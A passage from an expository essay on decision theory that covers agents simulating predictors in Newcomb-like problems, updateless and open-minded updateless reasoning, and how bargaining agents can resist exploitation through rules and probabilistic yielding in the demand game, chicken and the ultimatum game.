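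This has limits, at least for an agent that searches through all proofs in order of length. The predictor's program has to contain the number *N*. If *N* has no description shorter than its own digits, any proof about the predictor must be at least about log *N* symbols long, and checking all the candidates of that length takes more than *N* steps. By then the predictor has timed out. If *N* is huge but has a compact definition, such as a tower of exponents, a carefully written agent can finish in time.

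Another reply to Leong uses a long series of such problems, in which both sides know the outcomes of all the earlier ones. The predictor learns from experience, so if the agent keeps taking one box, the predictor will come to expect it, whatever the agent's program looks like. Only the agent's behaviour then matters, and the problem looks fair. But repetition also gives the agent an ordinary reason to take one box, because each choice affects later predictions. That reason disappears in the last round of a series whose length is known. If the predictor can foresee that the agent will take both boxes in the last round, the agent has no reason to take only one in the round before, and so on towards the start.

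Another objection, from a reader of Slepnev's post, is that the problem is ill-posed. The reader argues that a decision theory takes in a description of the world and returns a strategy, and that the world may respond only to the strategy. A predictor that reasons about the decision theory itself breaks this rule. But the rule would also exclude much ordinary strategic thinking, such as the human's reasoning in the demand game about how the opponent decides.

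### Can the agent trust the predictor?

A reader of LaVictoire's post noted that the agent in the losing case can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so it is arguably right to take both boxes. If ZFC were inconsistent, the predictor might find a "proof" that the agent takes both boxes whatever the agent does. An agent that can't rule this out can't prove that taking one box would bring the million.

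This argument didn't reassure the same reader. An agent that merely lacked information about the predictor should be unable to prove either that taking one box pays $0 or that it pays $1,000,000. This agent proves only that it pays $0. It has traced the predictor's search, found the box empty, and concluded that taking one box would leave it with nothing. It can't take into account that the box is empty because of how it reasons.

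Giving the agent an axiom that the predictor's system is consistent wouldn't fix this. A reader of Slepnev's post who considered the predictor's advantage unfair pointed out that the two systems can't each prove the other consistent without both being inconsistent. This follows from Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Taking away the predictor's advantage wouldn't help either. If the predictor also had only PA, it couldn't prove what the agent would do, and under LaVictoire's rules it would leave the box empty.

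Demski shows that the puzzle remains even when trust isn't an obstacle. He considers agents that use logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as the calculation goes on. Given enough time, such an agent learns to trust the results of stronger systems of axioms, so the difference between computing power and axioms no longer matters. An agent with much more time than the predictor can work out exactly what the predictor will do. If it then chooses the action that looks best, it still takes both boxes. To fix this, Demski proposes letting an early stage of the calculation choose a policy for using the later stages.

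Lack of trust may therefore explain why one particular agent can't prove that one box pays, but it isn't the root of the problem.

### Was the real choice made earlier?

Another response is that by the time the agent has run the predictor, it has no real choice left. The predictor worked out the agent's decision from the way the agent reasons, so if the prediction is fixed, so is the decision. The agent's real choice came earlier, before it was settled whether it would simulate the predictor and act on the result. At that point it faced an ordinary Newcomb's problem, and the argument for taking one box applied.

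This is right about where the agent loses the money. It also fits a suggestion by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz about functional decision theory. An agent following that theory supposes that its decision procedure returns a given answer, though this may be mathematically false. Schwarz objects that the theory's inventors don't explain how to work out probabilities on such a supposition. He asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which involves no mathematical falsehood. In Drescher's problem, an agent that supposes, before simulating, that it is the kind that takes one box should expect that box to be full. After the simulation, the supposition conflicts with what the agent has learned about the box's contents.

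But somebody still has to make the earlier choice. It could be the agent's designer, or the agent itself, since thinking takes time and the agent might decide while the predictor can still follow its reasoning. Suppose the agent reasons in PA, and the predictor uses slightly stronger axioms, has a fixed amount of time, and fills the box only if it proves that the agent takes one box. If the agent stops thinking long before the predictor does, it can reason that if it takes one box now, there is a short proof that it does, and the predictor will find that proof. It then takes one box and gets the million. It doesn't have to trust the predictor's axioms, because it only needs to know that the predictor will find this proof, not that the predictor never proves anything false.

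This agent gains by refusing to use its computing power, much as the second mover gains by refusing to see the first mover's demand. But it would stop early on every problem, including those where more thought would help. Ideally, it would stop early only when it recognized that it was facing this kind of predictor. To do that by proof, it would have to show that it still has time to make itself predictable and that the predictor will make no mistakes in a search much longer than the agent's. It seems very unlikely that it could have both proofs at once, because by the time it could be sure of the predictor, it would probably have thought for too long to be predictable.

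## Looking, but answering by a rule chosen beforehand

Refusing to look and stopping early both protect an agent by leaving some of its abilities unused. In a 2009 discussion of the game of chicken, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a rational agent should never regret having such abilities, because it can always use less computing power than it has and, whatever it learns, can act as it would have without knowing. He thought that an agent that regrets its own power in chicken must be using a decision theory it would want to replace.

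Somebody objected that the agent can't simply decide to use less computing power, because an opponent that can't simulate it may not trust it to hold back. Yudkowsky answered that what matters is how the agent responds to what it learns, not how much computing power it uses. It should respond to offers that it wants opponents to make, but not to most threats, because responding to threats would give opponents a reason to make them. The agent can then look as much as it wants, as long as it has decided beforehand how it will respond to what it sees.

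### Three agents in the demand game

Three agents each play the demand game with 10 units against an opponent. The first looks at the opponent's demand and picks the best response. The second can't look and asks for 5. The third looks and follows a rule. If the opponent asks for 5 or less, it asks for whatever is left, and if the opponent asks for more, it asks for 5.

Each agent might face a fixed opponent, which picks the same number whatever the agent's policy, or an adaptive opponent, which picks its number based on how it expects the agent to respond. The table shows what each agent earns.

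| Agent | Opponent fixed at 9 | Adaptive opponent | Opponent fixed at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks and picks the best response | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Can't look and writes 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Looks and follows the rule | 0 | 5 | 7 |

The adaptive opponent writes 9 against the agent that picks the best response. Against the agent with the rule, it gets what it asks for up to 5 and nothing if it asks for more, so it writes 5. The rule therefore protects the agent as well as an inability to look would, and it also lets the agent collect 7 from an opponent that asks for only 3. The rule does worse than best-responding only against the opponent that writes 9 no matter what the agent does, so the choice between the two depends on how common such opponents are.

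A rule that the opponent knows can always do at least as well as a known action chosen without looking. Let π be a policy, π(b) the action it prescribes after seeing *b*, and b\*(π) the choice of an adaptive opponent who knows the policy. Then

$$\max_\pi\, u_1\big(\pi(b^*(\pi)),\, b^*(\pi)\big)\;\ge\;\max_a\, u_1\big(a,\, b^*(a)\big).$$

The right side is the most the agent can get by committing to a single action *a*. The left side can't be smaller, because "do *a* whatever you see" is itself a policy. Free information can't hurt a lone decision maker for the same reason, since they can still take the action they would have chosen without it. "Always pick the best response" is also a policy, so the best policy is at least as good as that too.

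The rule also makes coordination easier. Players who can't see each other's numbers have to rely on both thinking of half, but once the opponent knows the rule, the opponent's only best response is to write 5.

This argument doesn't require the rule to be fair. The agent could demand whatever is left if its opponent demands 1 or less, and demand 9 if its opponent demands more. An adaptive opponent would then demand 1 and leave the agent 9, unless the opponent had a rule of its own.

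### Making the rule known, and keeping it

The rule protects the agent only if the opponent knows it. Against any particular demand, an agent that picks the best response does at least as well as one that follows the rule, so a secret rule has the same weakness as a secret refusal to look.

However, it may be easier for the agent to prove that it follows a rule than to prove that it is ignorant. The rule here is to find the best response and raise it to 5 if it is lower. An opponent that could never run the agent's program might still be able to check that the program's last step raises any lower number to 5. The opponent would still need to know that this program is the one that will play, but it wouldn't have to rule out every way the agent might have learned the opponent's number.

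The agent must also keep to the rule after looking. If it sees a 9, following the rule means getting 0 when it could have had 1, and in chicken it means crashing. Real ignorance has an advantage here that the table doesn't show, because an agent that hasn't looked doesn't know that the demands will clash and so isn't tempted to give in.

The agent can lose less by keeping the rule if it sometimes gives way. A reader of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024), an essay about the limits of such rules, suggested going straight against a committed driver just often enough to make him regret committing. Suppose the stronger driver always goes straight when the weaker one swerves, and goes straight with probability *r* when the weaker one has committed to going straight. With the payoffs used here, committing brings the weaker driver 1 − 11*r* on average and swerving brings him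 −1, so he prefers to swerve if *r* is above 2/11, or about 18%. At that rate, a stronger driver who meets somebody with no steering wheel averages about −2.6, instead of the −10 he would get by always going straight.

The same trick works in the demand game. If the agent answers a 9 by taking the remaining unit half the time and writing 5 otherwise, the opponent averages 4.5 by writing 9, which is less than the 5 it could have had. Against an opponent that always writes 9, the agent averages 0.5 instead of nothing.

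Soto asked why anyone would want to go straight after learning that the other driver will. He suspected that the motive would mainly be fairness or concern for situations that didn't arise. He is right that an agent that judges each action by what it now expects to happen has no strategic reason left to go straight, so the reason has to come from the way the agent makes decisions.

### Updateless reasoning

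Updateless reasoning supplies such a reason, because an updateless agent keeps to the policy that looked best before it observed anything.

The standard illustration is a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. In Soto's version, somebody tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $100 and gives you nothing in return. If it lands tails, he pays you $1,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid the $100 after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

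$$\tfrac12 \times (-100) + \tfrac12 \times 1000 = 450$$

dollars on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the coin has landed heads, paying simply loses $100. An agent that updates in the ordinary way now gives tails a probability of zero and refuses. An updateless agent still gives it one half when it evaluates policies, so it pays.

In the demand game, an agent that sees a 9 and updates on it compares writing 1 with writing 5, and writes 1. An updateless agent compares whole policies using the beliefs it had before looking. If it thought the opponent was probably adaptive, it concludes that agents with the rule usually find a 5, so it follows the rule even after finding a 9.

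*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (Demski, 2019) distinguishes several versions of updateless decision theory (UDT). In the earliest, the agent sees an observation and uses its original probabilities to calculate which action would have the best expected payoff if its program gave that action in response. In a later version, the agent first finds the best policy and then takes the action it prescribes for the observation. The two versions usually choose the same action, but the later one coordinates the agent's responses to different observations.

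### When the observation is a calculation

The updateless agent described by Soares and Fallenstein writes 1 against a 9, which is puzzling if updateless agents keep to rules. A reader asked them why the agent doesn't reason that a human would be less likely to write 9 if it were known to write 5. One of them replied that most people agree an ideal agent should reason this way. The hard part is writing down an algorithm that does, and the version that searches for proofs does not.

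The difficulty is that the agent learns about the 9 by calculating. A coin toss is an event in the world, and before it happens the agent can reasonably give each side a probability of one half. But the opponent's number follows from its program, which the agent already holds, just as a digit of π follows from the definition of π. Standard probability theory requires certainty about everything that follows logically from what one knows, so an ideal reasoner would give the 9 a probability of 1 from the start. It would have no earlier beliefs to return to in which the opponent might have written 5.

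Real agents are uncertain about the results of calculations they haven't done yet, so they do have earlier beliefs. But Demski points out that revising those beliefs by thinking longer is itself a kind of updating, which UDT is supposed to avoid. A theory that ignored all updates would have to rely on beliefs formed before any thinking, and those would be nearly worthless.

A discussion below his 2019 essay shows how easily the problem returns. One reader argued that more thinking can't make an updateless agent exploitable. In the reader's example, a sane driver considers turning himself into a madman who never swerves, because he expects the agent to yield to madmen. If the agent would instead crash into him deliberately, he would foresee this and stay sane. The reader then defined an agent meant to behave this way. It takes the action for which it can prove the highest guaranteed payoff.

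Another reader asked how a human should play chicken against that agent if it had enough computing power to simulate him. He should go straight, because the agent will prove that he goes straight and conclude that swerving is its best move. The first reader agreed that the agent would swerve. To avoid swerving, the agent has to choose without treating the human's move as settled, even after proving that he goes straight.

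### Choosing the policy after a short calculation

In 2017, Demski proposed a compromise in which the agent thinks briefly, chooses a policy, and then thinks for much longer, using the results as the policy dictates. This differs from stopping early because the agent still does the long calculation.

His agent uses logical induction, the method described above for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Let *Pₙ* be the agent's beliefs after a run of length *n*, and let *f(n)* be a much shorter length, such as the logarithm of *n*. The algorithm has four steps:

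1. Run the logical inductor for *f(n)* steps.
2. Using these early beliefs, estimate the payoff *U* that the agent would get with each available policy *p*, and choose the best one. A policy is a program that takes the later beliefs *Pₙ* as its input and returns an action.
3. Continue the run to *n* steps.
4. Give *Pₙ* to the chosen policy and take the action it returns.

In symbols, leaving out some technical details,

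$$p^* = \arg\max_p\, E_{f(n)}[\,U \mid \text{policy}=p\,], \qquad \text{action} = p^*(P_n).$$

Occasionally the agent instead picks a policy at random, so that over a long series of problems it learns the results of different policies.

In the agent-simulates-predictor puzzle, the predictor has a run of length *g(n)*, which is shorter than *n*, so the agent can work out the prediction before it acts. But if *f(n)* is small enough compared with *g(n)*, the predictor can work out the agent's policy, which the agent chose before it knew the prediction. Taking one box is then the better policy, and the agent gets the million.

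Suppose the agent has a million steps and the predictor has ten thousand. An agent that settles on a policy after a hundred steps doesn't yet know whether the box is full, and the predictor has time to repeat those hundred steps. If the agent waited until step 100,000, it would already know what was in the box, and the predictor couldn't run long enough to reproduce its choice.

The agent's best policy depends on the predictor's rule for filling the box. If the predictor fills it whenever it is at least 95% confident that the agent will take only that box, the best policy is to take one box slightly more than 95% of the time. If the predictor puts in money in proportion to its confidence, the best policy is always to take one box.

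The same method could produce the rule for the demand game. The agent would have to settle on the rule before calculating the opponent's number, and the opponent would have to be able to follow the short calculation that produces the rule. In a version of counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin with a hard-to-compute digit of π, the agent learns to pay as long as *f(n)* steps aren't enough to find the digit.

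### How long is a short time?

The method works only if *f* is chosen well. Demski admits that the method gives no guidance on choosing *f*, and he called it a "dirty trick" that provides no insight. If *f(n)* is too large, the agent chooses its policy already knowing things it would do better to ignore, and if *f(n)* is too small, it chooses while its beliefs are still foolish. His results show only what happens eventually, as *n* grows, and a slower-growing *f* delays the point at which the agent becomes sensible.

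In his 2019 essay, he adds that logical induction guarantees almost nothing about the quality of beliefs after a short run. The agent could choose to think longer before it really decides, and sometimes this would be wise, but its early beliefs would have to be good enough for it to recognise how unreliable they are.

Readers of the 2017 post suggested ways around the problem. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for such puzzles at the very start and decide at once what to do about them. Demski answered that the agent's first beliefs wouldn't be good enough to recognise them. Richard Ngo suggested using an even shorter run to decide how to use the short one. Soto replied that each additional stage protects more against harmful knowledge but also gives more influence to even earlier and sillier beliefs.

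An agent may already know some things before it has a chance to choose *f*. Demski imagines an agent whose creator wanted it to plant flowers and ran it only after checking that it would. Planting leaves the agent worse off, but never existing would be worse still. If the agent chooses its policy before it has worked out that it exists, planting looks worthwhile. If it already knows that it exists, from its built-in assumptions or its senses, it may see no reason to plant.

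### Soto's objection

Soto argues that this difficulty has no general solution. An agent that lets its action depend on a piece of information can respond well to the facts, but other agents can use the information to influence it. Ignoring the information when it acts prevents this, but can lead to serious mistakes. How much each danger matters depends on which opponents the agent is likely to meet. It has to judge this before thinking much about them, since thinking about them may already tell it what they will do.

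Soto argues that if an agent learns everything first and then decides which information to use, that decision will depend on everything it has learned. In the demand game, an agent that has seen a 9 and considers ignoring it will find that it would get one unit less by doing so. If the decision doesn't depend on what the agent has seen, the agent made it in advance and is again relying on its early beliefs.

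Soto made the same point in his reply to Ngo. An agent can choose too early, with too little information taken into account, or too late, with too much. To avoid both, it would have to know which information to take into account. It could know that only if it happened to start with the right beliefs or had already thought hard about the question, which is what it was trying to postpone.

Yudkowsky objected to Soto's description of updateless agents as afraid of information. He wrote that an updateless agent doesn't need to stay ignorant, because it responds to what it learns as its past self would have wanted. He allowed one exception, an opponent that punishes the agent for learning something and harms itself in doing so. Soto accepted the correction and said that his argument didn't depend on fear. The agent still has to decide in advance which information will affect its actions, and it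 can decide badly.

Another reader thought that an agent could find its own mistakes by noticing when it would pay not to learn something. It must then be planning to handle that information badly, and it can change the plan. At worst, it can do what it would have done in ignorance. This is the 2009 argument again. Soto replied that an agent could guarantee this in every case only by being completely updateless, and then its earliest beliefs would govern everything it did.

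Another proposal was for the agent to stay updateless about observations but update on the results of calculations. Such an agent would pay after an ordinary coin toss, and it would never have a reason to avoid thinking. But it would lose the protection that matters most here. It could keep to its rule if it saw the opponent write 9, but it would write 1 if it learned of the 9 by running the opponent's program. The reader who made the proposal accepted this kind of loss in exchange for a simpler theory, and thought the agent could sometimes limit it by committing itself or building another agent to act for it.

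Soto doubted that there is a sharp line between calculation and observation. He also saw no guarantee that other agents wouldn't exploit an agent that always updates on calculations. A commitment wouldn't remove the difficulty, because the agent would have to make it before it had thought much about anything.

Soto's argument shows that no rule for handling information works for every set of initial beliefs. It does not show that agents with reasonable beliefs will usually go wrong, and he thinks almost all thinking is probably safe in practice. In the demand game, an agent needs to know little more than that most opponents respond to incentives. It can reach that belief long before it learns what a particular opponent has written, though it may be wrong about how many opponents do respond to incentives.

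### Revising a plan for possibilities nobody had thought of

An agent that chooses its policy early may also have overlooked a possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) considers agents that later think of one they had missed. A closed-minded agent keeps its old policy, while an open-minded agent works out which probabilities it should have started with, had it thought of everything it can think of now, and follows the policy that would have been best under them.

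Their example is a game of chicken between Alice and a driver who perfectly predicts her policy. He moves first, and Alice sees his move before making hers. She gets 0 if only he swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. Alice decides to always go straight, expecting him to foresee this and swerve, but then she sees him going straight.

It now occurs to her for the first time that he might be crazy, meaning that he goes straight whatever her policy is. Let *p* be the probability she thinks she should have given this at the start. A policy of always going straight would have given her an average payoff of −10*p*. A policy of swerving when he goes straight would have given her −1, because a sane driver would have foreseen it and gone straight too. She therefore swerves if *p* is above 10%. If she settles on 50%, for example, she compares −5 with −1 and swerves, while at 5% she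 compares −0.5 with −1 and goes straight.

The open-minded Alice revises her starting probabilities because she has thought of a new kind of driver, but she doesn't then update them on what this driver did. With ordinary updating, if she were sure that a sane driver would have swerved, seeing this one go straight would make her certain that he was crazy, and she would swerve whatever *p* was.

A sane driver can exploit her open-mindedness. If he foresees that going straight will make her think of crazy drivers and swerve, he goes straight, and she gets −1 instead of the 0 she would have got by keeping to her plan. Macé and colleagues also define a version of Alice who revises her plan only when doing so doesn't expose her to such exploitation. In this example, she always goes straight, and loses 5 units on average if half of such drivers really are crazy.

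Macé and colleagues use this example to prove that an agent can't always have both properties, and they prefer the version that is sometimes exploited. When a reader objected that an agent gives up value by revoking a commitment, they replied that Alice does what would have been best by the probabilities she now thinks she should have had. By those probabilities, she gives up nothing in expectation. The objection is stronger if opponents can see what kind of agent she is. Macé and colleagues acknowledge that a closed-minded policy may be easier to simulate and therefore more effective as a commitment, and that an open-minded agent might then want to become closed-minded.

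They leave open how Alice should arrive at *p*. She could treat the possibilities as equally likely, favour simpler ones, or think about the processes that produce drivers. Some philosophers suggest keeping the relative probabilities of the old possibilities the same when a new one comes up, but others object that the new idea may be evidence about the old ones. Soto thinks open-mindedness doesn't remove his trade-off. He sees open-mindedness as a way to explore which partial commitments look safe given what we now know about game theory.

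### Can an updateless agent learn?

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) gives another reason to revise one's starting beliefs. To learn about an unfamiliar world, an agent has to start by taking many possible worlds seriously, including some very strange ones. If it is updateless, the strange ones may influence it forever.

Suppose an agent initially thinks it has a 50% chance of ending up in a world ruled by lizards, who will reward it if its policy is to update normally everywhere else. If the reward is large enough, an updateless agent with these beliefs will refuse to pay a counterfactual mugger on Earth. Years of evidence that it lives on Earth won't change this, because it evaluates policies by its original probabilities. Similarly, an agent could write 1 against every 9 because of an imaginary world that rewards giving way.

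Demski also considers a mugger who tosses a coin once and then returns every week to ask for $100. If the coin had landed the other way, he would have brought $10,000 each week to an agent that pays. An updateless agent pays forever. Demski thinks many people who would happily pay the first time would feel foolish by the hundredth week. He suggests that an agent might update on each fact, but only after a delay, which would let it stop paying.

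He isn't sure that this is the right requirement, and it could weaken the rule in the demand game. An agent whose opponent wrote 9 every week would eventually take the 9 as given and write 1. A patient adaptive opponent who foresaw this might gain by continuing to write 9.

Demski considers the objection that an agent has no choice but to trust its own starting beliefs. He answers that people don't know exactly what theirs are, or which they would endorse after reflection. If they built a powerful AI and could narrow the right starting beliefs down to two candidates, they would want it to find out which was correct rather than treat both as equally likely forever. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* raises the related concern that the consistency updateless theories aim for can conflict with learning when taken to extremes.

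### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) offers a concrete way to combine the two. It divides the agent's starting beliefs into hypotheses and treats them as parties to a negotiation. The agent adopts the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over ordinary updating, which is the fallback if they fail to agree. The lizards' world can't dictate what the agent does on Earth, because the agent won't adopt a policy that leaves any hypothesis worse off than the fallback.

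It therefore matters how one divides the agent's beliefs into hypotheses. Suppose that "the opponent is adaptive" and "the opponent is fixed at 9" are separate hypotheses, and nothing else is at stake. If the agent adopts the rule in the demand game, it gains 4 units against an adaptive opponent and loses 1 against a fixed one. That loss would prevent the agent from adopting the rule, however unlikely a fixed opponent was. The agent could adopt the rule if both possibilities belonged to one hypothesis, or if the loss were part of a larger bargain that left the agent better off under every hypothesis.

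*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies the conditions under which agents maintain their properties over time, including their way of making decisions, and sketches basic results for several versions of UDT. This matters for the rule because an adaptive opponent has to predict how the agent will behave after it has looked, and by then the agent may have had a chance to change itself.

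A separate approach, infra-Bayesianism, uses several sets of probabilities instead of one and judges each policy by how it does under the worst of them. In discussions of an earlier form of it, one researcher described how an agent could learn to be predictable. Suppose the agent repeatedly meets a predictor that can simulate it only if it runs no programs that need a lot of computation. The agent can learn from experience that the predictor cooperates whenever the agent avoids such programs and also cooperates. But if a predictor examines only the agent's code, not its choices, the agent has nothing to learn from, and it takes both boxes.

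*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent that implements this approach. At each step, the agent calculates the worst-case expected payoff of every policy on a list, picks the policy with the highest, and draws an action from that policy. It then updates its beliefs on what it observes. The environment receives the policy as well as the action, so the agent can handle problems like Newcomb's.

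An agent of this kind could recognise the value of a rule that its opponent knows. If it were certain that its opponent in the demand game was adaptive, it would choose the rule, which would get it 5, over best-responding, which would get it 1. But if it also considered an opponent fixed at 9 possible, its worst case would be 0 with the rule and 1 with best-responding. It would then always best-respond, and an adaptive opponent who knew this would write 9.

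## Opponents that cannot adapt, and opponents that only look that way

Refusing to yield to a demand for 9 helps the agent only if its opponent can adapt. Against a fixed opponent, the agent loses one unit by refusing. The agent often can't tell which kind it faces, so it needs one policy for both.

### How many fixed opponents are too many

Suppose a share *r* of opponents always write 9. The rest write 9 against an agent that yields and 5 against an agent that refuses. An agent that always yields gets 1 from every opponent. An agent that always refuses gets 5 from the adaptive opponents and nothing from the fixed ones, for an average of 5(1 − *r*). Refusing is better when *r* is below 0.8.

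The same calculation works for other games. Let *G* be what the agent gains by refusing when its opponent is adaptive, and *L* what it loses by refusing when its opponent is fixed. Refusing is better if (1 − *r*)*G* is greater than *rL*, which means

$$r < \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

In the demand game, *G* is 4 and *L* is 1. In chicken, a stronger driver who never swerves gets 1 instead of −1 against adaptive drivers, and −10 instead of −1 against drivers who always go straight. *G* is therefore 2 and *L* is 9, so never swerving gives a higher average payoff only if fewer than 2/11 of drivers, or about 18%, are fixed.

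The agent may learn little about *r* from its own experience. If it has always yielded, every opponent has written 9, as they would have whether *r* was 5% or 95%. If it has always refused, only the fixed opponents have kept writing 9, so it can measure *r*. But then every refusal it carried out was wasted on an opponent it couldn't influence. The benefit came from opponents who wrote 5, which gave it nothing to refuse, so an agent that looks only at the cases where it refused will conclude that refusing never works.

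### Yielding some of the time

The agent can lose less by sometimes giving way, as in the previous section. In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky (2016) worked out how often it can do this without making it profitable for the opponent to be greedy. A responder should accept any offer that gives it at least its fair share, and accept a worse offer with a probability that leaves the proposer slightly worse off, on average, than a fair offer would.

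If 5 is the fair share, the agent should yield to a demand *d* above 5 with probability just under 5/*d*. The opponent then averages just under 5, whatever it demands.

| Opponent demands | Agent yields just under | Opponent averages just under | Agent averages about | Average loss to the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 71% | 5 | 2.14 | 2.86 |
| 8 | 63% | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
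| 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.56 | 4.44 |

Yudkowsky wants the opponent's average to fall gently as the demand rises, so the probabilities should drop slightly faster than this.

Against a fixed opponent that writes 9, the agent now averages about 0.56 instead of 0, and adaptive opponents still write 5. Yielding some of the time is therefore better than never yielding if there are any fixed opponents, and better than always yielding if *r* is below about 0.9. The improvement is larger in chicken, where a refusal leads to a much larger loss.

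| Policy towards a greedy opponent | *G* | *L* | Beats always yielding if *r* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand game: never yield | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Demand game: yield just under 5/9 of the time | 4 | 0.44 | 90% |
| Chicken: never swerve | 2 | 9 | 18% |
| Chicken: swerve just under 9/11 of the time | 2 | 1.64 | 55% |

These figures apply when the opponent knows this particular agent's policy. If it knows only what agents do on average, a few who yield too readily can make the rule fail for the rest. Yudkowsky calls such agents doves. In his example, most responders accept an offer of $3 out of $10 with 70% probability, so the proposer would average $4.90, slightly less than the $5 from a fair offer. Doves accept it with 90% probability, which would bring the average to $6.30. If more than one responder in fourteen is a dove, the proposer earns more by offering everyone $3.

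In the demand game, if one agent in ten always yields to a demand for 9, the others can yield no more than about half the time, instead of 56%, if that demand is to stay unprofitable. If more than 5/9 of agents always yield, demanding 9 is profitable even when the rest always refuse.

The opponent must also have no other opportunities. If it can move on to another agent with the same rule without losing anything, it needs fewer than two attempts on average to get its 9. Yudkowsky warned about this in the 2013 post that introduced the idea, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. When an agent works out how much somebody loses from a refusal, it has to count their other opportunities.

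### When the two sides disagree about what is fair

The 2013 post proposed a deterministic rule, which was to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have under a fair one. In Yudkowsky's example, two players who know each other's programs play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 12 if they always cooperate and 8 if they always defect. One player should turn down a bargain that gives it 9 and the other 14, because accepting would reward the other for demanding it. But it can accept a bargain that gives it 10 and the other 11, because the other would have got 12 by being fair.

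This lets players cooperate some of the time even if they sincerely disagree about what is fair. Suppose two people are dividing 10 units. She thinks an even split is fair, while he thinks he should get 6 because he did more of the work. If he makes the proposal, he asks for 6, and she accepts with probability just under 5/6. He averages just under 5 and she averages about 3.33. If she makes the proposal, she asks for 5. He thinks her fair share is 4, so he accepts with probability just under 4/5, and both average just under 4.

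He can't gain by exaggerating. If he held out for 7, he would still average no more than 5 when he made the proposal, and he would average 3 instead of 4 when she did. But even honest disagreement loses them between 1.7 and 2 of the 10 units on average.

In the comments, Stuart Armstrong suggested a method that loses less. Each player receives what the other player thinks is fair for them. She would get 4 and he would get 5, so they would lose only one unit. Another reader objected that each player then controls only the other's payoff and has no reason to be generous. Even a slightly spiteful player would assign the other nothing. Under Yudkowsky's method, a player who assigns the other less also gets less.

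Some waste may be unavoidable. Armstrong proved that if a bargaining method never wastes anything, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse, it always gives some players a reason to lie about their preferences. Yudkowsky developed his method in response to this proof.

Neither version explains what makes a division fair. An even split is an obvious choice for 10 identical units, but as a reader of the 2013 post pointed out, there is no standard way to compare one agent's payoffs with another's. Yudkowsky assumed that each player already had some notion of fairness. *Cooperative Oracles*, which formalizes the idea, also starts by giving every player a "fair set" of outcomes in which they don't feel exploited.

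### Who made the program?

Suppose the agent meets a very short program that prints 9. Nothing the agent does can change the program's output, so it looks like a fixed opponent. But its maker, who collects the 9, may have written it because they expected the agent to yield to simple programs. The maker could have written a different program if they had expected the agent to resist.

Yudkowsky thinks the agent should treat such a program differently from a natural obstacle. It would be absurd to refuse a harvest because the field kept an "unfair" share of the grain. But if a robot rejects every offer below $9, and the agent believes somebody designed it, the agent should offer $9 with at most 55% probability. If agents always gave in to simple programs, anyone who could rewrite their own code would become a simple program that insists on $9.

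People seem to make a similar distinction. Yudkowsky cites an experiment by Armin Falk and colleagues in which responders could receive $2 out of $10. They were much more willing to accept when they knew that the experimenter had forbidden the proposer to offer more.

The case for refusing such stand-ins is that the maker, when writing the program, could have made it ask for 5, and would have done so if they had expected the agent to refuse a 9. It doesn't matter that the program itself can no longer respond. In the calculation above, *r* should include only opponents that would have written 9 whatever the agent's policy, which excludes this program, however simple its code.

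The agent's policy can influence even a maker who cannot simulate it, because the maker could still know in general that agents of this kind refuse, just as the human in the demand game knew that the agent would best-respond.

#### Makers who hide

Makers who plan to exploit the agent have a reason to hide their plans. Suppose the agent investigates every program that writes 9. It yields if the program seems to have arisen without a plan to exploit it, and refuses if it discovers such a plan. Let *m* be the probability that a maker can hide the plan successfully. A disguised program that writes 9 earns its maker 9*m* on average, while a program that writes 5 earns 5. The maker therefore does better with the disguised program only if *m* is above 5/9.

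Below that level, the agent can safely yield to every program that looks innocent. Above it, the agent has to refuse some of them, yielding with probability just under 5/(9*m*). If makers can always hide their plans, this probability falls to 5/9, the same as if the agent hadn't investigated. Innocent programs are then refused as often as disguised ones.

In *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2020), rational players bargain with stubborn ones, who always repeat the same demand and never accept less. The stubborn players choose that demand freely at the start, so they can adapt before making it but not afterwards. Sanktjohanser finds equilibria in which both types make the same opening demands, but none in which the demands fully reveal who is stubborn.

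#### Makers who never thought about the agent

An agent can also be too suspicious, refusing an offer when refusal leaves it worse off and deters nobody. In a discussion of *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game*, one participant argued that even an updateless responder should accept 5% from a proposer that always offers it without any thought and has nobody further back controlling it. The same goes for a program whose author picked the number 9 long ago for some unrelated reason.

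The agent might therefore make an exception for programs whose makers hadn't foreseen that it would yield. This seems safe at first, because anyone who wrote a program to benefit from the exception would have foreseen that the agent would yield, so the program wouldn't qualify.

But the exception rewards makers for not having thought about the agent. A maker who vaguely suspects that the agent exists has a reason to write the program quickly and avoid finding out more, and it is hard to say whether such a maker is innocent. To apply the exception, the agent would also have to know what the maker had in mind, which may be impossible to learn from the code.

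Makers can adapt to agents without thinking about them. A company might try several bargaining programs and keep the one that earns the most. If agents yield, the company will end up with a program that writes 9, even if nobody there has considered why it works. If agents refuse, the company will drop that program. Natural selection can adapt opponents in the same way.

An opponent that evolved may therefore be fixed in a single meeting but adapt over many generations. Refusing can make such opponents rarer, but only if enough agents refuse for long enough to affect how well greedy opponents do. An agent that meets one of them only once might as well treat it as unable to adapt.

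### Does fixed behaviour survive?

Economists have studied populations in which players who can adapt compete with players whose behaviour is fixed. In most of these models, players meet at random to play a game, and types that earn more than average become more common. Economists can then check whether the cleverest type takes over.

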